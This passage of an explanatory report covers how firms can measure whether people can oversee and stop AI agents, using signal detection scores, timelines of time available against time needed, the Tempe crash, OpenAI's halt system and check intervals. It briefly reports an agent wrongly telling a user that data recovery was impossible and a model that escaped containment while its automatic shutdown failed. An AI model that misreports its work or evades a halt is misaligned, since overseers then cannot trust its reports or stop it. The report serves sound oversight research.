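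An engineer can tell the two apart by logging in with the agent's own account and trying to delete a dummy record. If the database blocks the deletion, the limit is enforced, at least for that route. The engineer should then try indirect routes, such as running a script or using a colleague's password left in a shared file. Asking the agent to delete the record and watching it decline gives evidence only about how the agent tends to behave, which may change with the wording of the request.

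Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had said recovery was impossible. A user who believed the agent might have given up on a recovery that would have worked. Testing whether people can reverse an action requires a trial restoration from backup, because the agent's opinion is not evidence either way.

### Signal detection as a measure of overseers

A drill with a loud alarm tests how people respond, but not how often they notice errors that set off no alarm. Researchers measure that with signal detection theory, which assesses how well someone picks out a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

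The method sorts an overseer's judgements into four kinds. A hit is a wrong action that the overseer flags, and a miss is one that slips through. A false alarm is a correct action that the overseer flags, and a correct rejection is one that the overseer rightly lets pass. Suppose the database agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and an employee has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate:

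| | Employee flags it | Employee lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 8 hits | 2 misses | 10 |
| Correct actions | 999 false alarms | 8,991 correct rejections | 9,990 |

The employee catches 8 of the 10 errors but also raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the 1,007 flags point to a real error. If each flag takes two minutes to investigate, checking them all takes over 33 hours. Colleagues would soon stop taking the flags seriously. Because errors are rare, almost everything the agent does is correct, and even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real catches.

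The hit rate alone is a poor score, because an employee who flagged every action would catch all 10 errors without any skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, warns that scoring only the hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. In the database case, one might be that two customer records with different surnames belong to the same woman, who changed her name when she married.

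Signal detection theory combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person can tell wrong actions from correct ones, and is 0 for someone who guesses. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before flagging something. The person flags readily if c is negative and reluctantly if it is positive.

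The employee in the example has a sensitivity of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a criterion of 0.22, which means the employee is slightly reluctant to flag. Suppose a manager wants fewer false alarms and tells the employee to flag only clear cases. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and sensitivity stays at 2.12, the hit rate falls to about 42%. The employee then raises 100 false alarms instead of 999, but catches 4 errors instead of 8. To keep the 80% hit rate with 1% false alarms, the firm would have to raise sensitivity to about 3.17, for example by showing both customers' dates of birth next to each proposed merge.

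An assessor can measure both rates by planting known errors among the agent's real proposals. When there are few planted errors, people often find all of them, and z of 100% is infinite. A standard correction adds half a hit to the hits and one to the number of errors, so an employee who finds all 5 planted errors scores 5.5/6, or 92%. Planting too many errors is also a mistake, because people may look harder when they expect an error every few minutes than when they expect one a month.

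Published hit and false alarm rates also need care, because papers may define these terms differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means that a person accepts correct advice from an AI system, and a false alarm means that they accept incorrect advice. That kind of false alarm would count as a miss for someone overseeing the database agent.

### Experiments with people who oversee AI

The experiment that most closely resembles real work with an agent is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent produced correct code, and in others it produced either a silent defect, which passed the available checks, or one that visibly failed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt.

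Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had checked something, but their generic checks would have given the same result whether or not the code was right. An employee makes the same mistake by checking only that a merged customer record displays properly. The record would display properly even if it combined two different people, and only comparing the original records would reveal the error.

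If an assessor pools visible and silent errors, the hit rate depends heavily on the mix. An employee who catches 95% of visible errors and 30% of silent ones scores 88.5% on a test with nine visible errors for every silent one, and 36.5% when the proportions are reversed. The firm should measure the two rates separately and give more weight to silent errors, since ordinary software can often catch the visible ones.

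Tests of intervention need to measure how accurately people find errors, because people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual detailed record of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A firm that asked its employees whether the new display helped would probably have concluded that it did.

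A long record of an agent's steps can affect people in two ways, which d′ and c can distinguish. The record may look so thorough that people find errors harder to spot, which lowers sensitivity (d′). Or it may make them doubt everything, which shifts the criterion (c) and produces more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out both hypotheses but tests them on AI models acting as overseers, so its findings may not apply to people.

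Workload also affects whether a person can intervene. Faas and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The amount of checking needed can also differ between agents with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

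These experiments are small, and most participants were checking code or answers rather than stopping an agent mid-action. They support general caution about silent errors better than they support any particular hit rate, so the firm has to measure its own.

### What records of agent use can establish

The largest body of data on how people supervise agents in practice comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells, for which the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Anthropic's model, Claude, classify the data instead of reading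 it themselves.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| The same, users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that users interrupt, about 10 sessions of experience | 5% |
| The same, experienced users | About 9% |
| Tool calls with some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

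Full auto-approval means the agent acts without asking the user to approve each step. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The researchers regard the 73% figure as an upper bound because, when they checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that these sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where errors may be harder to find. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

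The 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, so agents that make thousands of small file edits weigh heavily in it. An agent that matched the average would still take 80 irreversible actions in every 10,000 calls. Some calls came from safety tests and had no real effects, and Anthropic could not always tell which. An error in a reversible action can also go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse.

An interruption rate measures how often people stop the agent. It doesn't measure successful intervention, because it doesn't account for how often they should have stopped it. Suppose two employees each supervise 1,000 turns, 20 of which would do harm. The first interrupts 90 turns, including 5 of the harmful ones. The second interrupts 50, including 18 of the harmful ones. The first has the higher interruption rate, 9% against 5%, but prevents at most a quarter of the harm, while the second may prevent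 nine-tenths.

People also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 19% of cases, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Even an interruption aimed at an error may come too late. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a log of interruptions doesn't show either effect. To measure intervention from the log, the firm would need to know which turns were going wrong, which interruptions came before the harm and what happened afterwards.

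Claude Code's own pauses do not fill the gap. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure, so they offer no protection when it confidently merges the wrong customer records.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

A person who passes a test of intervention may fail the same test months later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Over a longer period, people may also lose the skills they need to judge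 the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed this problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation, because operators get less practice at handling failures as the machine does more of the work.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and the interviews support parts of this account. One user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some interviewees had relaxed deliberately because the task was unimportant. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

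The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on older research on automation, recent studies of AI use and users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure whether people overseeing agents caught fewer errors as the months passed. There is good evidence that people lose focus when an automated system seldom fails, but it is much less clear how quickly this happens with AI agents and how much rest or practice would help.

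Anthropic's researchers interpret experienced users' behaviour more hopefully. In their view, new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. If people were giving up on oversight, we would expect interruptions to fall. The researchers conclude that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

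Approvals don't prove safety, since an employee who clicks "approve" 600 times in a morning may be checking nothing. But the data don't show that the experienced users were catching more errors. The researchers acknowledge that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who is supervising. New users also start with a setting that requires approval, so part of the change may come from people learning to turn it off. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works.

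Monitoring does not suit every action either. For rerouting, an alert employee with a good alarm may do better than a tired one who approves every change. But deletions finish too quickly for monitoring to help, even when the employee is experienced, so the firm could reasonably monitor route changes and require approval for deletions.

The firm could also test whether its overseers' performance declines over time by planting errors at the start and end of a shift, and again after six months. Hit and false-alarm rates together would help identify the cause. If an employee's hit rate falls from 80% to 42% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, sensitivity has dropped, and the employee may be tired or out of practice. Shorter shifts, rotation between tasks and some merging by hand might help. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 1%, the employee can still tell good merges from bad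 ones but has become reluctant to object. More rest would probably do little, and the firm should look at how managers respond when someone delays work unnecessarily.

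## Comparing the time available with the time needed

A drill may show that the on-call employee can undo a wrong traffic change in six minutes. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the servers can handle the misdirected traffic, so the assessor has to measure both times. Both vary each time, so comparing their averages can make a procedure look much safer than it is.

### Drawing the timeline

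The assessor starts by putting every event on one clock. Suppose the database agent sends requests to the wrong server at 10:00 on a weekday morning, and an alarm rings as soon as the queue begins to grow:

| Clock | Event | Part of the time needed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent makes the wrong change and the alarm rings | | Server log |
| 10:01 | The employee opens the alarm | Noticing, 1 minute | Unannounced drills |
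| 10:03 | The employee finds the change that caused the queue | Understanding, 2 minutes | Drills with unfamiliar faults |
| 10:04 | The employee decides to restore the old routes | Deciding, 1 minute | Drills with an observer |
| 10:05 | The employee has logged in and pressed the button | Acting, 1 minute | Console log |
| 10:06 | The queue stops growing | System response, 1 minute | Trials on the test copy |
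| 10:10 | The server begins to drop requests | | Load tests and past incidents |

The time available is ten minutes and the time needed is six. Both start when the alarm rings. If the alarm had rung at 10:03 instead, the employee would have had only seven minutes, even though the agent made the same mistake at the same moment.

The time needed includes the wait after the employee presses the button until the queue stops growing. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method for estimating how often people fail at a safety task, counts time the same way. If operators have to cool a reactor below a set temperature, the time required includes the cooling itself, which typically takes much longer than starting it.

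An assessor can easily count the servers' one-minute response twice. The employee's last useful moment to press the button is 10:09 because the servers take a minute to respond. An assessor who ends the time available at 10:09 has already counted that minute and should leave it out of the time needed.

The NRC starts its clocks slightly later, when operators acknowledge the alarm. By that convention, the employee has nine minutes and needs five. The spare time is four minutes either way, as long as both clocks start at the same moment. If an assessor took the ten minutes from a server log and the five from a drill that began with the employee already reading the alarm, the spare time would come out as five minutes, which is one minute too many.

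Some harm has no single deadline. If losses mount by the minute, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, the assessor can count the time available up to the point when losses reach the most the firm is prepared to accept.

Engineers can often calculate the time available from the way the harm builds up. The NRC gives the example of a tank, where the volume and flow rates determine how soon the water reaches a given level. Similarly, a server queue with room for 60,000 requests fills in ten minutes if it grows by 100 a second. During a sale, it might grow by 200 a second and fill in five minutes. Load tests on the test copy can check this calculation, and a simulation can repeat it for hundreds of quiet and busy days.

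Logs of real incidents are useful too, but they have gaps. If the employee restored the routes in time, nobody knows when the server would have begun to drop requests. An incident that nobody noticed has no response time, so the log's average covers only incidents that somebody responded to. Drills can fill that second gap if they begin with the alarm and take place while the employee is doing something else.

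### The chance of being too late

The queue fills faster on busy days, and some employees find the faulty change sooner than others. IDHEAS-ECA therefore treats each time as a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of every possible length. The chance of being too late, Pt, is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available:

Pt = P(T_required > T_available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt

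Here f(t) is the probability density for people having t minutes available, and 1 − F(t) is the probability that they need more than t minutes. The integral multiplies the two for every value of t and adds up the results.

The sum is easy if both times follow the bell curve and neither affects the other. The spare time then follows a bell curve as well. Suppose the employee has 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and needs 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2:

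average spare time = 10 − 6 = 4 minutes

standard deviation of the spare time = √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 minutes

chance of being too late = Φ(−4 / 3.6) ≈ 13%

The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The employee has four minutes to spare on average, but the firm still loses orders after about one in every seven or eight wrong changes.

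The same calculation shows what would help and what would hurt:

| Situation | Time available (average ± standard deviation) | Time needed (average ± standard deviation) | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 ± 3 minutes | 6 ± 2 minutes | 13% |
| Alarm rings three minutes later | 7 ± 3 | 6 ± 2 | 39% |
| Employees are two minutes faster | 10 ± 3 | 4 ± 2 | 5% |
| Employees' times vary half as much | 10 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 10% |
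| Queue fills at a steadier rate | 10 ± 1 | 6 ± 2 | 4% |
| Night shift | 10 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 | 84% |

If the alarm rings three minutes later, the chance of failure triples, even though the employee is just as quick and still has a minute to spare on average. The firm would also gain more from evening out the load on its servers than from making its employees more consistent, because the time available varies more than the time needed.

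An analyst who cannot estimate a range for the time available may enter a single value, but the NRC warns that this makes the chance of being late look too small. In the example, assuming that exactly ten minutes are available every time would reduce the estimated chance from 13% to about 2%.

The bell curve is a convenient approximation. It allows for negative times, which cannot occur, although this hardly matters when the average is several times the standard deviation. It is also symmetrical, whereas most crews finish at around the same time and a few take far longer. The NRC therefore recommends modelling the time required with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. These slow responses deserve the most attention because Pt depends heavily on how often an unusually slow response coincides with an unusually short deadline.

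The two times may also be correlated. A busy day fills the queue faster and may also slow down the employee's login. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance of being late would rise from 13% to 18%.

People can also fail with plenty of time left, for example by restoring the wrong routes. IDHEAS-ECA estimates the chance of such errors separately, as Pc, and combines the two:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

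If the employee would make a serious mistake in 10% of cases even with unlimited time, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.90 × 0.87, or about 22%. The method includes the effect of stress and hurry in Pc and assumes a normal working pace for Pt, to avoid counting deadline pressure twice.

### How analysts estimate the times

The comparison depends on the time estimates used. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, evaluated how analysts obtain them. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* lists the usual sources for the time required: walkthroughs, feasibility studies, recorded times from training, and interviews with experienced operators. Analysts typically reduce the results to one figure, such as the mean or the 95th percentile (the time within which 95% of crews finish). Jefferson and colleagues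 accept that single figures have served the industry well, but warn that they can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions.

They suggest building the distribution in two stages. The analyst starts with the ordinary variation between crews, which the team estimated from many control-room completion times in simulated accidents. The analyst then adjusts for anything known about the task that would make people faster or slower.

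IDHEAS-ECA includes a simple version of the first stage. PNNL compared several curves with the control-room times and found that a lognormal fitted best. Its shape parameter, which describes the spread, was 0.28, so the 95th percentile is 1.585 times the median. If the database firm knows only that its employees typically need six minutes, it can estimate that 95% of them will finish within 9.5 minutes.

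The shortcut relies on data from trained crews who were already in a control room. The NRC cautions that the results may be too optimistic for work elsewhere, where times may vary more. A database employee woken by a phone call responds under very different conditions from a reactor crew on duty. If the shape were 0.5 instead of 0.28, the 95th percentile would be nearly 14 minutes.

The firm could do better by asking about a range. In one of the NRC's examples, a team needs about 30 minutes to bring a portable generator into use, and a less experienced team needs 40. The analyst asks what share of crews would finish by each time. If half would finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40, those two points determine the curve. A single smooth curve fits badly when people fall into two groups, such as a day shift at the console and a night shift in bed. The analyst can then estimate five points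 on the distribution separately, or calculate each shift's chance of responding too late, as in the table above.

PNNL also held a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with four NRC specialists in human reliability and two industry risk analysts, described in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024). Two more people from the industry replied by email. The experts discussed good practice and limitations but did not estimate any times. The evaluation therefore offers guidance on careful estimation but little indication of how accurate such estimates are.

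Drills also leave some uncertainty. With a standard deviation of two minutes, the average of ten drills could easily be off by 0.6 minutes. That alone would move the chance of being late from 13% to between 10% and 17%, so the firm should treat it as roughly one in eight.

### Time margins

NUREG-1852, the nuclear fire guidance, handles variation without any distributions, through the spare time that it requires on top of the drill time. Besides the smoke and fear that a drill leaves out, this time margin covers the differences between one fire and another and between one crew and another. Engineers usually express it as a percentage:

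time margin = (time available − time needed) / time needed

For the database agent, the margin is (10 − 6) / 6, or 67%. While drafting a rule on these actions, the regulator consulted a panel of experts, who favoured a margin of about 100%, which means having twice the time shown in the drill. By that standard the firm would need 12 minutes instead of 10, and its chance of being late would fall from 13% to about 5%.

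A margin is easy to calculate and check, but it ignores how much the times vary. In one of the NRC's worked examples, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30, a margin of only 50%. The 95th percentiles are 24 and 35 minutes, so neither time varies much. If both times are lognormally distributed, the chance of being late is about 0.3%. The database firm's risk is roughly fifty times higher, even though its margin is larger. An assessor with only a handful of drills may have to rely on a margin, but one with enough data should calculate the probability of being late.

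The percentage margin also depends on when timing starts. If the firm measures both times from when the employee acknowledges the alarm, it has nine minutes and needs five, so its margin rises from 67% to 80% even though the servers and staff have not changed.

### Drivers who take back control

Road researchers have measured response times in detail because the driver of a partly automated car may have to take back the wheel at short notice. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, most of which put drivers in an urgent situation, and found that drivers took about 3 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. They also asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 for drivers who had been reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to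 26 seconds.

People respond faster when they have to, so a time measured in an urgent trial does not apply to a request that isn't urgent. The slowest times matter more here than the median, because ten seconds would be enough for the typical driver who was reading but too short for some drivers. A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may not yet understand the traffic, so these figures may cover only part of the time needed.

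*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or another device, and less time if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Timing employees in repeated drills may therefore underestimate how long they would need in a real incident. Times also varied more in groups with longer average times, so an assessor who raises the average for a night shift should raise the standard deviation too.

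UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, turns such findings into a design requirement. It covers systems that steer a car and control its speed within a lane on roads such as motorways. When the system nears its limits, it issues a takeover request, which it must escalate within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The system must also monitor whether the driver is available, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

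The rule guarantees drivers a minimum time without relying on them to use it. The database firm could do something similar by having a separate program restore the old routes if the employee has not responded. The queue fills within about five minutes on the worst 5% of occasions. Restoring the routes takes one minute, so the program would have to start about four minutes after the alarm to finish in time on the other 95%. By then the average employee has only just decided what to do, so the program would be the main safeguard, with the employee as a backup.

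### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

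| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down, away from the road |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
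| 1.5 | The system finds her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is fully in the path and steering around her is no longer possible; the system holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the system begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

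The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the operator got only 0.2 seconds of warning. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. With hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. To stop short of Herzberg, the car therefore had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before the impact, more than a second before the alert sounded.

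An alert at the first detection would have given the operator about four seconds to react, slightly more than drivers needed on average in the urgent simulator trials. But the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle in another lane at that point, and alerting for every such vehicle would make the alerts almost constant. Uber had introduced the one-second hold for a related reason, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Any pause to confirm a hazard reduces the time available to react, and in Tempe the hold took up one of the last 1.2 seconds.

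The NTSB concluded that an operator watching the road would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, even without the alert. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

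A design document for this car could have accurately listed a trained operator with a working brake pedal. To find the weakness, an assessor would have had to draw separate timelines for an operator watching the road and one waiting for the alert.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI developers have begun to publish their own stopping times. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company contains and monitors its models, and its *Control Room* described the system that stops them. The system, also called Control Room, tracks the research jobs in which a model is running, including those that train and test agents. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the output if Control Room itself breaks down.

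The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to stop the job, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide how to respond. The figure applies to OpenAI's research systems and is no guide to how fast a customer could stop an agent. It also covers only stopping the model's output, which does not necessarily undo a command the model has already sent.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that automated monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and watch its internal state, and that an automated investigator examines anything suspicious and can page staff. Noticing problems faster in this way takes considerable computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

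eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports a limit on the time for deciding. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the job. This is a good default, because indecision leads to a stop. But it also means that a job could run for 30 minutes and 35 seconds after an alert with every part of the procedure working as intended. The halt itself would account for about 2% of that time.

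An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how the parts of intervention time can add up. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Almost all the delay came after the alert was acknowledged. If the person had decided on a halt immediately, and the halt had worked within 35 seconds, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes instead of about 168.

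Averages are especially misleading for a stop control that usually works at once but occasionally fails. Suppose that a shutdown takes one minute in 19 cases out of 20, and that in the remaining case the automatic control fails and people need 150 minutes. If ten minutes are available, one shutdown in 20 finishes 140 minutes too late, even though the average is only about eight and a half minutes. The assessor should time the manual fallback as well as the automatic control, and find out how often people have to use it.

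For the database firm, halting the agent in 35 seconds would make little difference. If this replaced the one-minute system response in the timeline, the average time needed would fall from 6 minutes to about 5 minutes 35 seconds, and the chance of being late would fall from 13% to 11%. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because halting the agent would leave the wrong routes in place. An earlier alarm or a quicker way to find the faulty change would help the firm more.

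### How long an agent may run between checks

So far, the time available has been measured from a visible sign of trouble. But an agent's work can also deteriorate slowly without setting off any alarm, for example because the firm's traffic has changed since the agent was last tested. The assessor then has to decide how long the agent may run before someone checks it.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a formula for this:

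time between checks = buffer / drift

The buffer is the quality the system can sustain minus the lowest quality its owner will accept, with a further deduction for complicated work. Drift is the rate at which quality falls. In an example about a team of AI programs that write and review software, the system can deliver correct work about 86% of the time and the owner requires 75%. Deducting 4.6 percentage points for complexity leaves a buffer of 6.4 points. Quality falls by 1.2 points per unit of time, so the system can run for 6.4 / 1.2, or about 5.3 units, before the buffer is used up.

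Suppose that after a thorough check 98% of the database agent's traffic changes are sound, and the firm will accept no less than 94%. The firm deducts one percentage point from this 4-point gap because the agent chooses among many servers, which leaves a buffer of 3 points. If quality falls by half a point a week, the agent can run for six weeks.

Six weeks would be too long in practice. When Azevedo tested the formula in simulations, the time shrank in proportion to the drift, as predicted, but the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. Correcting for that gives five weeks. This is also an average, and in the underlying model, quality fluctuates as it falls and crosses the limit before the average time in more than half of all runs. A cautious firm might therefore check every three weeks.

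The firm must also measure drift before anyone corrects the agent's work. Azevedo uses the term "masking" for the mistake of measuring it afterwards. In the software example, 62% of the work at the review stage was correct before correction and 90% afterwards, so someone who saw only the finished product would greatly overestimate the programs' accuracy. If the database firm uses a separate program to restore bad routes, it should include the restored routes when it measures drift. Otherwise the agent could get steadily worse while the measured drift stayed close to zero.

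The simulations use the same assumptions as the formula, so they test its arithmetic more than its fit to real agents. The formula also assumes that quality declines at a steady rate, but an update to the underlying model could change the agent's behaviour suddenly. The firm would then need a new check immediately, even if none was scheduled.

An average level of quality does not protect against a single mistake that is serious and permanent. To catch such a mistake in time, the interval between checks plus the time needed to correct it must fit within the time before it becomes permanent. Suppose a firm delays every deletion its AI agent makes by 24 hours, and an employee needs two hours to find and cancel a wrong one. The agent may make a mistake just after a check, so the checks can be no more than 22 hours apart. The firm currently checks once a week. Even if the employee spotted every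 wrong deletion still pending, they could cancel only those made in the 22 hours before the check, which is about 13% of the week.

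## Measuring how predictable a system's behaviour is

If a firm knew which of its agent's deletions were likely to be wrong, it could check only those instead of checking all of them every 22 hours. People sometimes use "predictability" to mean this ability to anticipate errors. They also use it for at least three other properties, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

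### Four meanings of predictability

Engineers who build flight software and reactor controls want a system to be consistent, meaning that it does the same thing whenever it meets the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also measure consistency, but they use "predictability" only for an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail.

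In debates about weapons, predictability usually means that an operator can foresee what a system will do. Roff and Moyes used the word in this sense, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross in its proposal to ban unpredictable weapons. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues discuss that proposal in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of research around a fourth meaning of predictability, in which a system is predictable if a person or another program can forecast from outside whether it will succeed or stay safe on a particular task. The forecaster does not have to foresee every step. For example, passengers setting off for the mountains in fog want to know whether a self-driving car will get them there safely, but don't need to know when it will turn the wheel.

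| Meaning | In the database example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent makes the same change each time it sees the same records | Repeat the task and compare the results |
| Recognising likely failure | The agent reports low confidence in the changes that turn out wrong | Compare its stated confidence with the results |
| Foreseeable to an operator | An employee can say beforehand which changes the agent will get wrong | Compare the employee's forecasts with the results |
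| Forecastable by an outside model | A separate program can say so | Compare the program's forecasts with the results |

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose the firm wants an agent to update the records of its 100 largest customers every month without someone approving each update. Two candidates each get 90% of the updates right. Agent A always fails on the same ten customers, who have separate billing and delivery addresses. Agent B has a one in ten chance of failing on each update, regardless of the customer.

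Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula averages these scores over all tasks. Agent A scores 1 on every customer, including the ten it always gets wrong, so its consistency is 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

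An employee with time to review ten updates a month can review those for agent A's ten difficult customers and remove all its failures. Reviewing the updates for ten of agent B's customers would remove, on average, only one of its ten failures.

A short test can hide this difference. Agent B has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row on any one customer (0.9⁵), so about 59 customers would show no failures. About eight would show two or more by chance. Reviewing those eight the next month would catch no more failures on average than reviewing eight customers picked at random.

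The consistency score itself is also too generous after only a few runs. With five runs per customer, agent B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded half the time at random would score 0.2 instead of 0. (An early version of the Princeton study had the opposite problem. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, explains that the original formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so scores from that version are not comparable.)

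Consistency helps people predict a system's failures only if they can find the pattern in them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each have an average success score of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a simple rule can predict either. Two others succeed and fail in patterns too complex for any simple rule. All six could perform the same way every time on the same road in the same weather, but a passenger could anticipate failures only in the systems with a recognisable pattern.

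### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent that cannot avoid a failure may still warn of it by reporting low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues judge these confidence reports with three scores, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. The assessor sorts the results into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and weights each gap by the band's share of the results:

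calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) |success rate − average confidence|

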